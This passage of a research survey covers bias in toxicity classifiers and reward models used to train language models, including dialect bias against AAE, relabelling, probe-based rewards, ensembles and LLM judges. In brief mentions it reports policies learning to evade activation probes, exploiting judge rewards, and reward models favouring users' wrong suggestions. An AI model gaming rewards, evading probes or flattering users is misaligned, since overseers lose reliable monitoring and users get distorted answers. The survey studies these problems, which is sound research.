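Zhou and colleagues first tried to remove bias from a toxicity classifier without changing any labels. In one method, debiased training, they train a simple model on only the suspect features, such as counts of swear words or a tweet's estimated dialect, alongside the full classifier. The simple model accounts for whatever those features predict, so the full classifier gains less from relying on them. They then discard the simple model. Their other method, data filtering, keeps a third of the tweets and drops those that a model classifies too easily, because such tweets may contain a shortcut.

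With debiased training, the classifier flagged 43.7% of harmless tweets containing swear words, down from 64.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The training helped less with dialect. The last three columns of the table come from a separate collection of tweets by users who had reported their own race.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
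|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Debiased training for dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| All tweets, some relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Keeping only the hardest third of the training examples lowered the correlation between AAE and toxic labels from 0.41 to 0.29, but the gap between the two groups of authors barely changed. Both methods assume the labels are correct, so a friendly AAE tweet that annotators marked as toxic can stay in the data, and the classifier then learns from the wrong label.

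The researchers therefore changed the labels. They gave GPT-3 four examples of AAE translated into white-aligned English and had it translate the AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic. For example, "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass" became "don't be mad if I forget about you". If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as non-toxic. This relabeling changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

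Relabelling removed about a quarter of the false alarms on AAE. It also produced the lowest ratio in the table, but training on a random third of the data came close without any repair, so that result is weaker evidence for relabelling. The method can't correct the swear-word shortcut, because a translation that keeps the swearing will often still count as toxic. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE and could add toxicity of its own. They recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers instead. They didn't train a language model on the improved classifier.

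### A reward trained to recognise identities

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used a repaired classifier as a reward. They trained BERT on Civil Comments to do six tasks at once. Two were detecting toxicity and naming its type, such as a threat or an insult. The other four were identifying mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. The tasks share BERT's internal representation, but each has its own output layer. The hope was that a classifier trained to recognise "Muslim" as a religious identity would be less likely to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

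For the toxicity task, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters objected and as non-toxic only if none did. They left out everything in between, about 22% of the comments, so the data for this task included no comments that only a minority of raters objected to.

They then used PPO to train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on this reward, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For testing, they also used BOLD, a set of openings from Wikipedia sentences about people from different groups. The figures below are Perspective scores over 20 continuations per prompt.

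| Prompts | Maximum toxicity before | After | Toxicity probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | 0.642 | 0.174 | 0.700 | 0.040 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.357 | 0.118 | 0.234 | 0.005 |
| BOLD, African Americans | 0.499 | 0.220 | 0.447 | 0.018 |
| BOLD, European Americans | 0.462 | 0.214 | 0.374 | 0.018 |
| BOLD, women | 0.525 | 0.223 | 0.525 | 0.022 |
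| BOLD, men | 0.493 | 0.215 | 0.434 | 0.020 |
| BOLD, religions | 0.493 | 0.243 | 0.453 | 0.020 |

Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and the gap in toxicity probability between African and European Americans closed. Perplexity changed by less than 10% for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religion, so the text on that subject got worse in some way.

These results don't show that the six-task design reduced bias. Faal and colleagues didn't train a second policy on an ordinary toxicity classifier, so the same improvement might have come from any toxicity reward. The six-task classifier did detect toxicity much better than the ordinary one, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.894 against 0.766. But Faal and colleagues didn't report how often each classifier wrongly flagged harmless identity mentions, the error they had set out to fix.

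BOLD also tests text about groups, not text written by them. Faal and colleagues didn't measure how well the policy handled AAE or have people rate its outputs. A policy that changes the subject whenever a prompt names a group could get equally good scores. In one printed sample, the policy continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a film, its studio and "the remaining key players in the project". One sample can't show whether such continuations were typical, but human raters could have judged that.

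### Rewards from the model's internal activity

Another repair scores the policy's internal activations as it writes, rather than its text. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with toxicity probes. They were mainly interested in behaviour that the text may not reveal, such as deception, but chose toxicity as a test case because it is easy to measure. They didn't expect probes to reduce toxicity more than a text classifier would.

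Training a policy against a probe risks teaching it to evade the probe, which would then stop working as a detector. To test this, the researchers trained Gemma-3-1B, a Google model that hadn't yet had alignment training. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five replies to a toxic comment. Either a text classifier or a probe picked the best and worst replies, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on these pairs. They then measured how well other probes could still detect toxicity, using both probes kept out of training and new probes trained on the updated model.

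| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training on the text classifier produced the lowest rate, but each percentage comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of three to four points, so the gap between 11% and 15% could be chance. More surprisingly, training on a text classifier made toxicity harder to detect inside the model than training on probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the features a probe uses because it relies on them to separate preferred replies from rejected ones. They ran each condition only once, describe the results as noisy, and can't tell whether the policy had lost its toxic tendencies or merely wrote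 clean text despite them.

The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz cite experiments by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which language models learned to evade simple probes during reinforcement learning but did not learn to evade some more elaborate ones.

These probes offer little protection against dialect and identity bias. Wehner and Fritz labelled the probes' training data with a RoBERTa classifier from Detoxify, then used the same classifier to score the final replies. If the classifier flags harmless AAE as toxic, the probes learn to do the same, and the evaluation can't reveal the mistake.

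### Averaging several classifiers

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers, in the hope that a text which fools one won't fool the rest. How much this helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. If each of $k$ classifiers makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

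Averaging ten classifiers cuts the variance of the error to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 82% if the correlation is 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all ten share, such as scoring AAE 0.1 too high. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes looked quite different from one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but they were all trained on the same classifier's labels, and using ten instead of one didn't reduce toxicity further.

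A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest reward from any member. This guards against text that one classifier wrongly scores highly, but it makes false alarms more common. If five classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless AAE texts, independently of one another, about 23% of those texts ($1-0.95^5$) will be flagged by at least one classifier. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another* that ensembles smooth a reward as a whole but can't remove a specific unwanted feature.

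### Language models as judges

Developers now most often replace an old classifier with a general-purpose language model that is given written criteria. The prompt contains a definition of toxicity and the text to be judged, and the model's verdict or rating becomes the reward. Developers can change the definition without retraining anything, and they can ask the model how severe a text is, which Perspective's score was not designed to measure.

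These judges often detect more toxicity than classifiers such as Perspective. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.45 for Perspective on posts from communities for otome games (a genre of romance games). A larger model isn't always better. GPT-4o scored 0.55 because it missed 60% of the toxic posts, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.75. Cost also matters when a judge has to score every training sample. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model even though GPT-4.1 nano agreed better with human ratings, because OpenAI's service cost nearly ten times as much.

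Language model judges still have the old bias against AAE. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched texts in AAE and standard English and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes for the AAE version. The last column shows, by calculation, how strongly training with $\beta=0.1$ would favour the standard version if the reward were the share of favourable answers.

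| Question | Average gap for AAE | Models with a gap in this direction | Factor favouring standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 | 2.5 |
| Is the writer angry? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 | 4.6 |
| Is the person hireable? | −0.305 | 19 of 19 | 21 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.774 | 19 of 19 | 2,300 |

The gap for toxicity is far smaller than the 0.89 between Perspective's scores for "I saw him yesterday" and its AAE version. It was measured on only 20 pairs of messages, all expressing confrontation or frustration, and Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features. But the choice of criterion can matter more than the choice of model. A developer who adds "professional tone" to a judge's instructions may create much stronger pressure against AAE than an old toxicity classifier did, without mentioning dialect.

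*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that direct comparison strengthens dialect bias, so judges that choose between two answers may do worse than those that score one at a time.

Newer models have lexical shortcuts too, including one for the word "you". Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' verdicts with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or a similar word, but 51% of those that contained at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

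All seven language models in the study had this bias, and showing a model the comment being answered didn't remove it. A policy trained to write comments with such a judge as its reward would likely learn to stop addressing people directly. The judge would then rate its comments as less hostile, but readers would probably find them colder. But Yue didn't find the bias in Haiku's judgments of chatbot dialogues, so a reward for chatbot replies may not have this problem.

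None of these studies trained a policy on the judges they tested, but when Liu and colleagues trained policies on other language model judges, the policies learned to exploit those judges.

### Removing one bias at a time

If a reward has a known bias, a developer can try to subtract just that bias. Fein and colleagues did so with five reward models trained on human preferences, four of them among the best available. To find how a model represents hedging, for example, they collected its internal activity for many answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without those words. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ before the model computed its reward:

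$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

After this step, $h'$ no longer varies along $p$, so hedging can affect the reward only in ways that the direction doesn't capture.

The method reduced three fairly simple biases: against hedged answers, about an answer's length and, in three of the models, about its position in a list. Before the correction, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged, and they preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Some of the newer models marked down long correct answers, the opposite of the older model's length bias, probably because their developers had overcorrected. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

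Even on questions they could judge correctly, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction couldn't reduce this flattery without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

A researcher could build a direction for AAE in the same way, from paired texts. Fein and colleagues didn't try this, and they list fairness among the concepts they expect to be hard to correct this way. The difficulty is that a classifier's directions for AAE and toxicity can overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, removing the AAE direction shortens the toxicity direction to $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$ of its length, which removes some real information about toxicity along with the bias.

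Even a successful correction can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one of the same reward models, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, training left both unchanged. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty also discourages the model from doing it.

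Lamparth and colleagues proved that a test on fixed texts can't reveal this kind of substitution. They kept the reward, the correction and the test set the same and varied only the starting model. The correction succeeds for one starting model, succeeds with a side effect for another, moves the bias to another feature for a third, and overcorrects for a fourth. Any score computed from the test set is identical in all four cases, because the test set never changed. Telling the cases apart requires measuring the quality of the trained policy's own output and the features that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published papers on such corrections that they surveyed reported all of this.

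They also retested the correction from Fein and colleagues' paper, which shares several authors with theirs. The correction improved the quality of the chosen answers with four of the five reward models and reduced it with the fifth.

Repairing one bias in a toxicity reward could also strengthen the effect of another, even when the two features are unrelated. Some recipes, including the one by Faal and colleagues, adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the policy near a fixed KL divergence. Suppose half of a model's outputs contain harmless swearing and, independently, half mention an identity, and the classifier lowers the reward equally for both. With a divergence of 0.4 nats, training cuts each feature from 50% to about 20% of outputs. If someone then repairs the classifier's mistake about swearing, the recipe lowers $\beta$ until the divergence is back at 0.4 nats. All of that divergence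 now comes from avoiding identity mentions, which fall to about 9% of outputs instead of 20%.

### A check before training

No repair so far removes every known bias, and the KL penalty penalizes good and bad changes alike, so a reward is worth testing before it is used. Published work suggests four steps, some better supported than others.

The easiest check is to score pairs of texts. Some pairs should get the same score, such as a sentence in AAE and its mainstream English version, or a harmless sentence with "gay" replaced by "straight". Others should differ in a known direction, so "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" should get a higher sentiment score than "I thought it would be awful, and it was". For pairs that should score the same, the gap in reward has to stay below $\beta\log 2$, or about 0.07 when $\beta=0.1$, to keep training from more than doubling the odds of one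 text against the other. The check must use the reward in the same form as training, because a small gap between two probabilities can be a large gap between their logits.

Paired tests are the best supported of the four repairs. HateCheck and CheckList established them for classifiers, and Mire and colleagues applied them to reward models. But a test that varies only one kind of cue can miss a bias. All 19 of Törnberg's models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white ones, so a test that swapped only names would have missed the large penalty for dialect.

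The safest choice is to have AAE speakers write the pairs in the form that the policy will produce, such as answers to a user's question. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that AAE produced by rules or by a language model underestimates the effects of real dialect. Mire and colleagues, however, found a more consistent bias with their rule-made texts than with their human-written ones.

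Pairs can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of, but best-of-n can reveal others. A developer can draw 1,000 outputs per prompt from the starting model, score them, and read the highest-scoring one among the first 10, the first 100 and all 1,000. If these outputs become repetitive, switch to mainstream English, stop mentioning certain groups or drift off topic as $n$ grows, training will probably push the policy the same way. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections with best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, using at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and flattery throughout. For a toxicity reward, swear words, identity mentions and dialect are also worth tracking.

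Best-of-1,000 sampling will seldom produce very rare outputs, such as seventeen repetitions of "great", but reinforcement learning could make them common. A short training run is therefore the better test where a developer has the resources for one. Neither paper tried this check on a toxicity classifier.

A second evaluator helps if it was trained on different data. Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective because both were trained on Jigsaw's data. A language model judge is more independent, but both it and Perspective may still penalise AAE, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement. High overall agreement with people isn't enough to show that an evaluator is reliable. In Yue's study, Haiku's ratings agreed with the human labels better than a Gemma model's did, yet they gave a more distorted picture of where in a discussion toxicity occurs. Comparing error rates for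 texts with and without a given feature is more informative.

That comparison requires human ratings, ideally from members of the groups that the reward might treat unfairly. They are the most expensive step, but a judge can make them go further. Let a judge give $N$ outputs the verdicts $f(x_i)$, each 0 or 1, and let people label a random $n$ of them, with labels $y_j$. The estimated share of toxic outputs is then

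$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-f(x_j)\big)$$

The second term corrects the judge's average error, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Suppose a judge flags 14% of a large set of AAE outputs. In a human-labeled sample of 300, it wrongly flags 4% of the outputs and misses another 1% that people call toxic. The corrected estimate is 11% (14 − 4 + 1), with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 300 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 1.8 points.

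Yue uses a more refined version of this correction that selects which comments people should label. A thousand labels were enough to show that a trend in Haiku's verdicts was false. The correction has to be made separately for each group of raters, because an unbiased average can hide a minority's view. Zhou and colleagues and Mire and colleagues call for involving AAE speakers, but neither group tested how much those speakers' ratings would improve a policy.
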